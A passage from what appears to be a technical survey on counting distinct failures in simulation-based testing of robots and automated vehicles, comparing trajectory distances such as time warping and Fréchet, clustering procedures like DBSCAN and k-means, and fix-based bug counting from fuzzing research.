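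An embedding distance of 0.2 has no physical meaning. A tester can calibrate it by asking people to judge a sample of pairs of failures as same or different, then choosing the threshold that best reproduces their judgements. The calibration holds only for the network that produced the embeddings, so two laboratories with different networks would each need to do their own before comparing counts.

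### Matching trajectories in time

The simplest trajectory distance is the pointwise distance, which adds up the differences between two trajectories at each step. Suppose two robots move along a line and their recorded positions are (0, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 2, 2). They make the same movement, but the first starts a step later. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the pointwise distance is 2.

Dynamic time warping lets one step match several. It must keep the steps in order and leave none out, and it chooses the matching with the smallest total difference. In the example it matches both zeros of the late starter with the other robot's single zero, then 1 with 1, then the late starter's 2 with both of the other robot's twos. Each match costs nothing, so the distance is 0. To compute it for sequences a and b, a program fills in a table in which C(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first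 i steps of a with the first j steps of b:

C(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + the smallest of C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j−1).

The table starts from C(0, 0) = 0, with infinite cost elsewhere along its outer edge, and its last entry is the distance.

Like time warping, the Fréchet distance lets the timing stretch, but it uses the largest gap instead of the sum of the gaps along the best matching. The usual illustration is a person and a dog walking separate paths, each free to stop but not to turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

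The two measures can rank the same pairs differently. Suppose a car drives straight ahead and the simulator records 100 positions. A second car takes a parallel path 0.1 metres to the side, and a third matches the first except for one recorded position 5 metres off the line. Under time warping, which sums the distances, the second car is 10 metres from the first and the third is 5. Under the Fréchet distance, the second car is 0.1 metres away and the third is still 5, so the ranking reverses. A tester looking for brief, large departures would prefer Fréchet, while one looking for sustained drift would prefer time warping.

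Grouping failures by time-warping distance can also give inconsistent results, because two failures at zero distance from each other can be at quite different distances from a third. For example, the sequences (0) and (1) are 1 apart, and (1) and (1, 1, 1) are 0 apart, but (0) and (1, 1, 1) are 3 apart. A threshold of 2 would therefore link (0) to (1) but not to (1, 1, 1). Dividing the total by the number of matched pairs fixes this example, but not the problem in general.

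Whether to ignore timing depends on the requirement. If an arm waits half a second for a camera image and then drops the cup in the usual way, the delay can be ignored, but it matters when a car fails by braking too late. For example, if 0 means the brake is off and 1 means it is on, one car might record (0, 1, 1, 1) and another (0, 0, 0, 1). The second car brakes two steps later, but the distance under time warping is 0. Time warping can also miss a timeout, because an arm that runs out of time may follow the same path as one that finishes, only more slowly.

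A common compromise is to limit how many steps apart two matched steps can be. With a limit of one, the distance between the two braking cars is 1, while the distance between the two robots that started a step apart is still 0. The tester then has to decide how long a delay is harmless, which depends on the machine and its task.

### Recordings of different lengths

A pointwise distance requires recordings of equal length, but failures happen at different times, so their recordings differ in length. Biagiola and Tonella, Xu and colleagues, and Bartlett and colleagues all add zeros to the end of the shorter recordings. Suppose two robots fall in the same way, but one stands for one time step longer, giving torso heights of (1, 1, 0.2) and (1, 1, 1, 0.2). After zero-padding, the first becomes (1, 1, 0.2, 0). The differences are 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.2, so the Euclidean distance between these identical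 falls is √0.68, or about 0.82.

The distortion grows with the difference in length. In Biagiola and Tonella's version of Humanoid, the robot starts with its torso at a height of about 1.4, and a successful run lasts 300 steps. If one robot falls at step 100 and another falls the same way at step 200, zero-padding puts their trajectories about 14 apart, because it compares the second robot's standing height with zero for 100 steps. If two robots fall at the same step and their heights differ by 0.3 over the last ten steps, their trajectories are only about 0.95 apart. A tester who groups failures by this distance will mostly group them by when they happened.

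Zero is also a real value in each of these recordings. In Biagiola and Tonella's coordinates for Parking, (0, 0) is the centre of the car park, so padding places a crashed car there for the rest of the test. In a signal that measures distance from the centre of the road, zero means perfect driving, so padding records a car that has left the road as driving perfectly.

Padding carries some useful information. A Parking run fails either when the car hits something or when it runs out of time, and the run's length often distinguishes the two. But a tester who wants to use duration can record it as one number and choose its weight, instead of including it indirectly through a hundred zeros of padding.

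Repeating the last recorded value instead of adding zeros removes the artificial jump but leaves the delay, so the distance in the small example is still 0.8. Aligning the recordings at the moment of failure and comparing only the last three steps gives a distance of 0, as does time warping. Aligning at the end suits failures with a short build-up, but the comparison may miss a mistake made long before the crash.

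### What the recorded signal leaves out

A distance can be computed only from what the tester recorded. The Parking and Humanoid recordings contain the same signals in all three studies, but the driving recordings differ. Biagiola and Tonella record the car's position, as do Bartlett and colleagues, while Xu and colleagues record its sideways distance from the centre of the road.

| Signal | Recorded by | What it leaves out |
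|---|---|---|
| Car's position while parking | Biagiola and Tonella; Xu and colleagues; Bartlett and colleagues | The direction the car faces, although the task requires the right one |
| Height of the walking robot | Biagiola and Tonella; Xu and colleagues; Bartlett and colleagues | Whether it fell forwards, backwards or sideways, and what its legs did |
| Car's position on a track | Biagiola and Tonella; Bartlett and colleagues | Where the road was, so the same mistake on two tracks looks different |
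| Distance from the road's centre | Xu and colleagues | Where on the track the car left the road, and on which side if the distance has no sign |

For road departures, distance from the centre seems the better choice, because it lets a tester recognise the same drift on two different bends. Position is more useful for finding out whether a single bend causes all the departures. Recording both takes little extra work, since the simulator already computes them, but the tester then has to decide how to weight them, as with the parameters of a scene.

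A tester can also reduce a trajectory to a feature vector, a short list of numbers describing the failure. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated tests in which one car tries to make the vehicles behind it crash. For a single-lane platoon, the features include which vehicles hit each other, the time until the collision, the share of hard accelerations and the average distance between vehicles. For a multi-lane highway, they include which vehicles hit each other, the speed at impact, and the shares of hard steering and hard acceleration. Because the lists differ, distances from one test can't be compared with distances from the other.

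Feature vectors need no padding or time alignment, and an engineer can read them directly. But features recorded only at the moment of impact don't show how the crash came about. A car that brakes too late and one that accelerates by mistake may both hit the car ahead at 8 metres per second. The mixture that Chang and colleagues use partly solves this, since hard accelerations summarise the whole run. Humeniuk and colleagues keep more of the build-up by comparing how the two cars moved just before the crash.

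### Trajectories of robot arms

A robot arm's movement may show very little about a failure, so the recording also has to include the object the arm is carrying. If the controller follows a fixed sequence and a cup slips out of the gripper on the way to the shelf, the arm carries on, and its joint angles match those of a successful run.

The cup's pose is its position and orientation. Comparing poses brings back the problem of units, since a tester must decide how many degrees of tilt equal a centimetre of movement. One solution is to average how far a set of points on the cup's surface moves between the two poses. This expresses rotation in centimetres, and the same angle counts for more on a large object than on a small one. A round cup without a handle needs an adjustment, because turning it about its own axis moves the points but changes nothing that matters. Measuring from each point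 to the nearest point on the cup in the other pose largely removes that difference.

The order in which objects make and break contact is a coarser description. A slip can be written as a list of four events: the gripper touches the cup, the cup leaves the table, the cup leaves the gripper, and the cup lands on the table. Edit distance is the smallest number of events that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one list into another. If the cup also strikes the shelf before it falls, the list has one extra event, so its edit distance from the original slip is 1. A missed grasp with no contact has an empty list, so its edit distance from the original slip is 4.

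Contact lists ignore small shifts in position and speed, so near-duplicate failures often have identical lists. They also leave out how hard the contact was, so a cup that falls 2 centimetres and a cup that falls 40 centimetres produce the same list. A bouncing cup can touch and leave the table many times within a second, and the tester needs a rule for merging these touches. Detecting contacts on a physical robot may require touch or force sensors, while a simulator usually provides the contact events directly. For engineers repairing a pick-and-place controller, it is reasonable to compare contact lists first, then use object poses to separate failures that share a list.

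### Early searches that rewarded different trajectories

Testers began to put trajectory distances into the search itself once they noticed how repetitive its results were. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) worked on a method that treats the search for failures as a reinforcement-learning problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. In their tests, the search controlled how pedestrians moved and how much noise the car's sensors received. It was penalized for unlikely actions, and penalized heavily if the run ended without a failure. Any failure earned a reward of zero, whether or not the search had already found it, so the reward did not favor finding new ones.

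The effect appeared in a test with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. The original method strongly favoured one outcome, in which the lead car stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian then walked too close to it. An engineer can do little about this kind of failure, because the car has already stopped.

Corso and colleagues changed the reward for reaching a failure. They cut each trajectory into n consecutive segments and replace each segment with its centre, the average of its positions. If the centres are c₁ to cₙ for one trajectory and e₁ to eₙ for another, the dissimilarity is

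D = (|c₁ − e₁| + … + |cₙ − eₙ|)/n,

where each term is the straight-line distance between two centres. The new reward is the average dissimilarity between the current failure and the highest-scoring failures found so far, multiplied by a constant that the tester sets.

This distance handles unequal lengths without padding with zeros, but it is unaffected by overall speed. With two segments, the positions (0, 1, 2, 3) have centres at 0.5 and 2.5. A car that takes twice as long, with positions (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3), has the same centres, so the distance is 0. A delay still affects the distance when both runs have the same length. In the earlier pair, (0, 0, 1, 2) has centres at 0 and 1.5, and (0, 1, 2, 2) has centres at 0.5 and 2, so the distance is 0.5.

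Because the reward averages distances, it can also rate an exact repeat as highly as a new crash. Suppose the search has recorded two crashes that are 10 apart. An exact repeat of one has an average distance of 5, because it is 0 from one and 10 from the other. A new crash halfway between them is 5 from each, so it earns the same reward. Rewarding the distance to the nearest recorded crash would give 0 for the repeat and 5 for the new crash. Bartlett and colleagues' averaged scene distance has the same weakness, as does average pairwise distance when testers use it as a score.

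Corso and colleagues report that their changes, which also included a reward for crashes where the car was at fault, uncovered a larger and more varied part of the failure space. In *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (December 2019), Du and Driggs-Campbell reported that their method found more diverse and relevant failures at a simulated crossing than the original method did. A search that is rewarded for a distance will tend to produce large values of that distance, so a convincing test should measure variety in some other way.

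### When scenes and trajectories disagree

Nearly identical scenes can lead to very different behaviour. In one drive from Zhong and colleagues, the speed of the car ahead determines whether the car under test hits a crossing pedestrian. At 3 metres per second, the leading car hides the pedestrian until late, and the car under test crashes into them. At 4 metres per second, the pedestrian comes into view earlier and the car under test brakes in time. At 2 metres per second, the car under test sees the pedestrian late but is moving slowly enough to stop. A scene distance places the crash between two successes, each only 1 metre per second away.

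The same scene can produce different trajectories. Biagiola and Tonella run each walking and driving scene ten times because those simulators are not fully repeatable, and they count the scene as a failure if more than half the runs fail. Such a scene has up to ten failing trajectories, which may show several kinds of failure. If a tester keeps only one of them for comparison, the kind that gets counted depends on chance.

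Distant scenes can also end in the same crash, most simply when they differ only in things that never affected the car. A trajectory distance can group these crashes together, but only if the recorded trajectories leave out those differences. If a car hits a pedestrian in the same way at two crossings on opposite sides of a simulated town, the two trajectories are hundreds of metres apart in map coordinates but can be almost the same when measured relative to the pedestrian.

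Some methods combine both kinds of distance. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ali, Stocco and colleagues, 2026) compares sections of road to choose a small set of tests from 32,580 simulated roads. The method cuts each road into straights, left bends and right bends, then uses time warping to compare how sharply the bends curve along their length. When two bends differ a lot in length, it slides the shorter along the longer and keeps the best match, because a test of the longer bend also covers the shorter.

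Their distance therefore measures redundancy more than sameness. Two bends with a constant curvature of 0.02 per metre, one 20 metres long and the other 40, count as identical in shape, although the car turns about 23 degrees in the first and 46 in the second. A car that drifts slowly outwards might stay on the road through the shorter bend but leave it in the longer one.

Ali and colleagues capture such differences by adding four numbers from the drive: how much the speed, steering angle and rate of turning vary, and the car's average distance from the centre of the road. They scale each number to between 0 and 1 and average the four absolute differences. The final distance weights this average and the difference in shape equally. The four numbers don't record the order of events, so an early swerve and a late one can produce the same values.

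Adding the driving data greatly increased the share of failures that the selected tests retained. For roads from the AmbieGen generator, selection by shape alone kept about 170 roads per set and 18 per cent of the failures. With the driving data, it kept about 185 roads and 82 per cent of the failures. For the other two generators, the share rose from 5 to 70 per cent and from 3 to 65 per cent. These averages do not quite match the paper's results for individual sets, which have at most 19 failures each, but the mismatch is too small to explain the increases.

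The comparison is weaker evidence about distances, though. The driving data came from earlier runs of the same tests, and a test failed when the car left the road. Average distance from the road's centre directly indicates this, so the combined method already had information about the roads on which the car had driven badly. A tester choosing among roads that no car has driven would not have that information.

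Ali and colleagues then ran the selected roads with a second driving network of a different design. On average, only 34 per cent of the failures overlapped between the two networks, and they recommend relying mostly on road shape when a test set is meant for several models. Replacing the controller can change the distances between trajectories but not those between scenes. A team that keeps a list of known failures from one software version to the next should therefore store the scenes and rerun them to get new trajectories.

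## Grouping failures into clusters

A distance measures how far apart two failures are, but counting distinct failures also requires a procedure that uses those distances to group them. Tests of robots and automated vehicles commonly use greedy filtering, density clustering, k-means or a fixed grid. These procedures can give different counts for the same failures and distance measure.

The cup example shows how much they can differ. The arm's grip slips when the cup starts between 10 and 32 centimetres along the table, the arm hits the shelf between 58 and 64, and the camera can't see the cup between 88 and 92. Method A found eight failures between 20.0 and 21.4, one at 60 and one at 90. Method B found failures at 12, 18, 24, 30 and 62.

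| Procedure | Settings | Groups for A | Groups for B | What happens to an isolated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy filtering | Radius of 6 cm | 3 | 3 | It counts as one group |
| Density clustering | Neighbours within 6 cm, at least 3 failures | 1 | 1 | The procedure discards it as noise |
| k-means with silhouette score | Both methods' failures together | 2 | 2 | It usually joins the nearest group |
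| Fixed grid | 10 cm cells, starting at 0 | 3 | 4 | It counts as one cell |

With these settings, none of the four gives the count by cause, which is three for A and two for B.

### Greedy filtering

In greedy filtering, the tester goes through the failures one at a time and keeps each one only if it is more than a chosen radius from every failure already kept. The count is the number of failures kept. AutoFuzz, the driving test tool by Zhong and colleagues, works roughly this way.

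The tester sets only the radius, but the count also depends on the order of the list, as it did with the crash speeds earlier. With failures at 12, 18 and 24 centimetres and a radius of 6, the tester keeps only 18 if it comes first, but keeps both 12 and 24 if either of those comes first. The average count over all six possible orders is 1.67.

When failures lie on a line, their order can change the count by at most a factor of two, because each kept failure can replace at most two others that are more than a radius apart. The factor can reach five in a plane and twelve in three dimensions. Two search methods that find the same failures in a different order may therefore get different scores. A tester can avoid this by shuffling the list many times and reporting the range of counts, or by sorting the list in a fixed way, such as most severe first.

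Greedy filtering never loses an isolated failure, because no other failure is close enough to replace it. It typically errs by counting a wide weakness several times. If a search finds failures throughout the 22 centimetres where the grip slips, filtering with a radius of 6 centimetres keeps two to four of them, depending on the order in which it processes them. The shelf collisions span only 6 centimetres, so they always count once.

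Humeniuk and colleagues use a distance threshold to remove near-duplicate crashes before counting unique ones. They describe each crash with 24 numbers giving the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight time steps. To choose the threshold, they built about 100 scenarios by hand, some similar and some distinct, and looked for the value that best separated the similar from the distinct. This ties the threshold to human judgement, which is better than picking a round number. They don't say in what order they compared the crashes.

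### Density clustering

Density clustering groups failures that lie close together. The usual algorithm, DBSCAN, has two settings, a neighbour distance ε (epsilon) and a minimum number of failures. A failure is a core failure if at least the minimum number of failures, including itself, lie within ε of it. DBSCAN puts core failures within ε of each other in the same cluster, adds any other failure within ε of a core failure to a cluster, and labels the rest as noise. The order in which failures are listed doesn't affect the number of clusters.

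In the cup example, let ε be 6 centimetres and the minimum be 3. Method B's failures at 18 and 24 are core failures, and those at 12 and 30 are each within ε of a core failure, so these four form one cluster. The failure at 62 is noise. Method A's eight failures near 20 form one cluster, and those at 60 and 90 are noise. A tester who counts only clusters misses both shelf collisions and the camera problem.

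DBSCAN can also chain distinct failures together, because ε limits the distance between neighbours but not the width of a cluster. Suppose another robot's grip slips between 10 and 32 centimetres and its arm hits the shelf between 35 and 45. If a search finds failures throughout both ranges, the gap between them is only about 3 centimetres, so DBSCAN with ε set to 6 centimetres merges the two weaknesses into one cluster.

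More testing makes chaining more likely, because new failures fill the gaps between earlier ones. If isolated failures count as groups of one, failures at 12 and 24 centimetres make two groups until the search finds another at 18, which joins them into one. A search method's count can therefore fall as it finds more failures. This cannot happen with greedy filtering if new failures are added to the end of the list.

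Discarding the points that DBSCAN labels as noise does more damage, because it removes the rarest failures. Suppose a weakness causes a failure in one of every 1,000 random scenarios, and a tester runs 1,000. The tester has about a 63 per cent chance of finding the weakness at least once, but only an 8 per cent chance of finding it three times or more. If DBSCAN needs at least three points to form a cluster, it would therefore discard the weakness in about seven out of eight of the searches that found it, even if its failures always lie close together.

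Discarding noise also rewards repetition. A search that finds ten weaknesses once each scores zero, while a search that finds a single weakness three times scores one. A tester comparing falsifiers wants the first search to score higher.

The remedy is to count every noise point as a group of one and set the minimum to 2. DBSCAN then gives the same count as linking all failures within ε of each other. With a minimum of 3, two failures that are close together but away from all others would both be noise and count as two groups.

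### DBSCAN in tests of driving software

Almanee, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *SCENORITA*, used DBSCAN to remove duplicates when they tested Apollo, Baidu's driving program, in simulated traffic. They describe each collision by eight features at the first moment of contact. Four concern the car: its location, speed and heading, and where on the car the collision occurred. The other four are the type, size, speed and heading of the road user it collided with. An automatic procedure sets ε. (They describe ε as the largest distance allowed between two points in the same cluster, but a chain of neighbours can stretch much further.)

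They don't explain how they treat isolated collisions, but their results show that they must count each one as unique. Their main search method found an average of 411 collisions, 386 of them unique. If every group had at least two members, 411 collisions could form no more than 205 groups. For there to be 386 groups, at least 361 must contain a single collision.

Almanee and colleagues compared three ways of generating traffic: their main method, an evolutionary search that can change every property of every road user; an evolutionary search that mostly swaps whole road users between scenarios; and random generation. They ran each method for 12 hours on each of three maps and repeated everything five times.

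| Average number found | Main search | Swapping search | Random generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violations | 1,368 | 1,258 | 1,225 |
| Unique violations | 1,026 | 831 | 826 |
| All collisions | 411 | 328 | 305 |
| Unique collisions | 386 | 246 | 264 |

Removing duplicates increased the main search's lead over the swapping search from 9 to 23 per cent. It also reversed the order of the swapping search and random generation on collisions. The swapping search found 23 more collisions in total but 18 fewer unique ones. Almanee and colleagues tested their main search against each of these methods but did not test the two against each other, so the reversal could be due to chance.

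Three of the researchers checked the clusters by hand in 18 of the 45 experiments and confirmed that violations in the same cluster were similar. This shows that DBSCAN rarely merged collisions that it should have kept apart, but the check could not detect similar collisions that had been wrongly separated. Wrong separation is the bigger risk here, because nearly all the unique collisions are groups of one. Location is one of the eight features, so the same driving mistake at two distant junctions is likely to count twice.

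*Misconfiguration Software Testing for Failure Emergence in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2024) adapts this procedure for ConfVE, a tool that changes the driving program's settings instead of the traffic. ConfVE reruns existing scenarios with altered settings to find violations that the default settings don't produce. Because simulations vary from run to run, it first runs each scenario ten times with the default settings. It then uses DBSCAN to compare each new violation with those from the default runs, and rejects any that joins a cluster as already known. ConfVE keeps the violations that DBSCAN labels as noise, because it counts isolated violations as new failures.

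In an example from Chen and colleagues, two collisions count as one failure because they happened about 5 metres apart and each vehicle had nearly the same speed and heading in both. A third collision counts separately because it happened more than 180 metres away and the headings were quite different.

ConfVE also uses "strict features": two violations that differ in one of these are counted separately, however similar they are otherwise. For example, a car may freeze at the same spot in two runs, once because its route-finding module failed to start and once because its planning module did. The car's location, speed and heading are the same, but the modules differ, so ConfVE counts two violations. This brings the count closer to a count by cause, at least for failures where the simulator records which module failed.

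According to the paper's abstract, ConfVE found 1,818 unique violations and can "reduce 74.19% of duplicate violations". The percentage is the share of all violations that ConfVE removed as duplicates, not the share of duplicates it removed. In the detailed results, ConfVE recorded 7,045 violations in total and kept 1,818 after clustering.

The 1,818 is also a sum over 11 experiments, each with its own combination of maps and scenarios, and covers two driving programs, Apollo and Autoware. If one invalid setting stops the planning module in three of those experiments, it adds at least three to the total, so the number of distinct defects is probably much smaller.

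Chen and colleagues compared ConfVE with pairwise testing, a standard technique that tries combinations of two settings at a time. Pairwise testing recorded more violations (7,691), but only 1,427 were unique. More than half of the total (4,338) were malfunctions in which a module failed to start. A tester who looked only at the raw count would have preferred pairwise testing, even though much of its testing budget went to repeating the same kind of malfunction.

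### Giving every failure a group

The final grouping method used by Humeniuk and colleagues puts every crash in a group. They decided against DBSCAN, arguing that density methods often leave many outliers that someone has to inspect by hand and that DBSCAN is sensitive to its settings.

Humeniuk and colleagues first write each crash as a series of events, with one entry per time step, such as the other car cutting in and then braking. They compare two series by edit distance and link each crash to a fixed number of its most similar crashes. A link between crashes at distance d has a strength of 1/(1 + d), so the strength is 1 for identical series and 0.25 for series that differ in three entries. The Leiden algorithm then divides this network into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. They chose the number of links per crash using about 100 scenarios that they had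 already sorted into seven groups.

Every crash is linked to the same number of nearest neighbours, however different they are from it. An isolated crash therefore usually ends up grouped with crashes it doesn't closely resemble. It stays in the data, unlike a noise point in DBSCAN, but a tester who looks at one or two examples from each group may never see it.

This grouping turned about 200 unique failures per driving controller into about 12 patterns. Humeniuk and colleagues then watched recordings from the groups and sorted the dominant patterns into two categories, unsafe sideways moves and failure to slow down.

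How finely they distinguished failures affected their comparison of two search methods. Both versions of their tool first train the other car to cause crashes. One version then varies the starting conditions with a genetic search, while the other uses random sampling. The genetic version found more unique failures for both controllers, with 31 per cent more for one of them. When they counted patterns instead, the genetic version's lead was about 10 per cent and not statistically significant.

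This does not show that random sampling is just as good. Ten per cent of 12 patterns is about one pattern, which is hard to detect with as few as ten repetitions. Both versions also spent the first 3,000 of their 4,000 runs on the same training step, so many of the patterns probably came from there. The more likely explanation is that many of the genetic search's extra failures were further examples of patterns that random sampling also found.

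### k-means and the silhouette score

K-means divides the failures into k groups, where the tester chooses k. It starts with k centres, assigns each failure to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its failures, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Different starting centres can give different groups, so testers usually run it several times and keep the result in which the failures lie closest to their centres overall.

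Every failure ends up in a group. An isolated failure may get its own group if k, the number of groups, is large enough. Otherwise it joins the nearest group and shifts that group's centre towards itself. The typical error is therefore a group that mixes unrelated failures.

Since the tester wants to know the number of groups, having to choose it in advance is awkward. A common solution is to try several values of k and compare their silhouette scores. For one failure, let a be its average distance to the other failures in its group, and b its average distance to the failures in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

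s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the failure is much closer to its own group than to any other. A score near 0 means it lies between two groups, and a negative score means it would fit better in another group. A failure alone in its group gets 0 by convention. The score for a value of k is the average over all failures. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) uses the score when grouping computer programs, to check whether the groups reflect real structure or are just an unreasonable division of the data.

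The average score can hide failures that fit their groups badly, because medium scores can have the same average as a mixture of very high and very low ones. *AIM* (2024), which groups inputs for security tests, therefore also measures how unequal the scores are. This matters for counting failures because the ones that fit badly are often the rare ones.

Biagiola and Tonella try every number of groups from two up to the number of failures. They accept a larger number only if its silhouette score is at least 20 per cent higher than the best so far, so that small random changes in the score don't add groups. Bartlett and colleagues use the same 20 per cent rule on trajectories and count each group as one unique failure.

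This rule tends to favour few groups because the search starts at two, and every larger number has to score much higher than the smaller ones. The silhouette score also cannot exceed 1, so once a grouping scores above 0.83, no other grouping can score 20 per cent higher.

This happens in the cup example. If the tester pools the 15 failures from both methods and asks for two groups, k-means separates the 12 grip failures from those at 60, 62 and 90, with an average silhouette score of 0.85. With three groups, k-means finds the three causes exactly, but the score drops to 0.84 because the camera failure at 90 is alone in its group and gets a zero. The tester would choose two groups even without the 20 per cent rule. With the rule, a third group would need a score of 1.02, which is above the maximum of 1.

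"Best so far" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the last score accepted or the highest score seen. Suppose the scores for two, three, four and five groups are 0.50, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.68. If the tester compares each score with the last one accepted, the rule selects four groups, because 0.62 is 24 per cent higher than 0.50. If the tester compares each score with the highest seen before it, the rule selects two groups, because no score is more than 12 per cent higher than the previous one. A paper that uses the rule should state which comparison it makes.

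Adding groups calls for caution because, when failures come in many tight pairs, the silhouette score can be highest with each pair as its own group. This can happen, for instance, when a search tries each scenario twice with a tiny change. The 20 per cent margin partly protects against this. But when the rule returns only two or three groups, one more group raises the count by 50 or 33 per cent, so a large percentage difference between methods can come from a single group. Testers can check for this by repeating the comparison with several numbers of groups.

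### Clustering methods together or separately

When a tester compares several search methods, the failure groups have to be the same for all of them. Biagiola and Tonella therefore put the failures of all methods into one set, cluster that set once (pooled clustering), and check which clusters each method reached. If each method's failures were clustered separately, the cluster counts would not be comparable, because the groups would be defined differently for each method.

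The silhouette score shows the problem clearly because it depends only on relative distances. Suppose method C finds failures at 20.0, 20.1, 21.0 and 21.1 centimetres, all caused by the weak grip. Method D finds failures at 20, 21, 60 and 61 centimetres, two caused by the grip and two by the shelf. If the tester clusters each method's failures separately, both methods get two groups. C's groups are 1 centimetre apart and D's are 40 centimetres apart, but each pair looks clearly separated within its own data. If the tester pools all eight failures, the best division is between those near 20 and those near 60, so C reaches one group and D reaches two.

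Clustering each method's failures separately and using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters can't show that a method found only one kind of failure. The score compares each cluster with its nearest neighbour, so it needs at least two clusters. A search that finds 50 slight variations of the same failure still gets a count of two or more.

A fixed distance threshold reduces this problem, since 6 centimetres means the same for every method. But if the tester clusters each method's failures separately, they still can't tell whether two methods found the same groups. In DBSCAN, a failure can also be noise in one method's data but part of a cluster in the pooled data. For example, A's collision at 60 and B's at 62 are each isolated when the methods are clustered separately, but they form a shared cluster when the data is pooled, with ε at 6 and a minimum of 2 points.

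Almanee and colleagues appear to have clustered each experiment separately, with an automatically chosen ε. If ε differed between search methods, the counts of unique failures were based on different standards of similarity. One common automatic method sets ε from the distances between each failure and its nearest neighbours. With this method, a search that produces many near-duplicates would get a small ε, so DBSCAN would merge fewer of its failures and the comparison would favour the more repetitive search.

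Pooled clustering makes each method's score depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Adding a third method can split or merge groups and change the scores of the first two, even though their failures have not changed. A method that finds many more failures than the others also has more influence on where the groups lie. Pooled counts from two papers are therefore not comparable, and a tester who adds a new method has to cluster all the failures again.

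### A fixed grid of cells

A tester can avoid re-clustering by setting the groups before the tests begin. In quality-diversity search, the tester chooses a few measurements that describe a scenario or a behaviour, sets their ranges, and decides how many cells to divide them into. The search then looks for the worst failure in each cell of this grid. Once the cells are fixed, the order of the failures doesn't affect the count, new failures can never lower it, and every method uses the same cells.

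An isolated failure fills its own cell and counts as one failure. The typical errors come from the cell boundaries. They can separate two nearly identical failures, and shifting them by 1 centimetre can change the ranking, as the cup example showed. A wide weakness also fills more cells than a narrow one, so counting cells overstates the number of things to repair.

Zhao and colleagues use such a grid to test vision-language-action models on a simulated robot arm. At the start of each rollout, they record the activity of the model's last layer before the one that produces arm movements, which gives between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers depending on the model. They average each number over the four rollouts of a scenario. They then use principal component analysis to reduce these averages to two values, and divide the range of each value into 100 equal parts, which gives a grid of 10,000 cells.

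The search is meant to maximise the sum, over all cells, of the highest failure rate found in each, so twenty near-identical scenarios in one cell add no more than the highest-scoring one alone. Each scenario is run four times and scores 0 if the robot fails every time, so a cell that adds to the sum contributes 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

The search also gradually reduces the reward for finding failures in a cell that it visits often. Each cell has a threshold that starts at 0, and the reward for a new scenario is its failure rate minus the threshold. After each visit, if the new failure rate is higher than the threshold, the threshold moves a tenth of the way towards it. If every scenario in a cell has a failure rate of 0.75, the reward is 0.75 for the first but only 0.26 for the eleventh. This pushes the search towards cells with few failures so far, while still letting it return to a promising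 one.

Each method runs 800 scenarios, which can fill at most 8 per cent of the grid's cells. If the scenarios were spread at random over the grid, they would occupy about 769 cells, so counting occupied cells would give nearly the same result as counting scenarios. The grid merges many scenarios only when a search concentrates on a small area. A coarser grid would merge more, but it would also group less similar scenarios together.

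The two measurements capture about half of the variation in the model's internal activity, so scenarios that differ only in the other half can share a cell. Zhao and colleagues also record the activity at the start of a rollout, before the arm moves, so a cell describes how the model responds to the scene rather than how the robot fails. A missed grasp and a collision can fall in the same cell if the two scenes produce similar activity in the model.

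Zhao and colleagues compare search methods by the number of suitable scenarios found and by the average distance between camera images of those scenarios. None of the searches tried to increase that distance directly. They don't use the grid for this comparison. To count occupied cells instead, a tester would have to use the same two components and the same ranges for every method. Each model would also need its own grid, because internal activity differs between models.

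## Labelling failures by their cause

Clusters and grid cells group failures that look alike, but such failures can have different causes. A tester can instead group failures by what would repair them. The clearest version of this idea comes from fuzzing, which tests ordinary software with a tool called a fuzzer that runs a program on many randomly altered inputs and records those that crash it. Fuzzers also find the same bug many times, but once developers have fixed the bugs, testers can group the crashes that each fix stopped.

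### One fix, one bug

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, use fixes to identify which bug caused a crash. If an input stops crashing a program after a developer fixes a bug, the input revealed that bug. Two inputs reveal the same bug if one fix stops both crashes. The fix has to be minimal, meaning that it repairs only one thing. Otherwise an update that repairs twenty bugs would cause them to be counted as one.

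This definition needs no distance measure or threshold. As long as exactly one fix prevents each crash, the groups can't overlap, and a chain of similar failures isn't a problem. Two crashes belong in the same group if and only if the same fix prevents both, whether they are nearly identical or at opposite ends of the chain.

Klees and colleagues applied the definition to cxxfilt, a small tool that turns a compiler's encoded names back into readable ones. They chose an old version because its developers had since fixed most of the bugs. They ran two fuzzers, AFL and a modified version called AFLFast, on it in repeated 24-hour trials, which produced 57,142 crashing inputs that were unique by AFL's own rule. They then built 812 later versions of the tool, one for each change to its source files, and ran every input on every version to see when each input stopped causing a crash.

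A crash can disappear without a repair. For example, a program that reads past the end of a list crashes only if it isn't allowed to access the memory there, so an unrelated change in memory layout can hide the bug. Klees and colleagues therefore built each version with tools that report such errors even when the program doesn't crash, and treated a report as a crash. They also read every change that had stopped a crash to check whether it contained more than one repair, and split the one that did into five.

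The final count was nine fixes. Another 98 inputs still crashed the newest version, and four others stopped causing crashes for reasons nobody could explain. Three of the nine bugs accounted for 98 per cent of the inputs, while the rarest accounted for two inputs.

| Counting rule | Count | Ratio to the nine bugs |
|---|---|---|
| AFL's coverage profile | 57,044 | 6,339 |
| Stack hash | 595 | 66 |
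| Fix | 9 | 1 |

The coverage profile records which jumps the program made between blocks of code. AFL counts a crash as new if its profile includes a jump that no earlier crash made, or lacks one that all earlier crashes made. If one bug makes a program crash on every input, but the program takes a different branch when the input starts with the letter "a", AFL reports two unique crashes.

A stack hash is coarser. When a program crashes, its call stack lists the functions that were running, each called by the next one down. The tester turns the top few names (here three) into a short code and treats crashes with the same code as duplicates. A bug reachable through many functions still gets many codes, and the most common bug in cxxfilt had 362.

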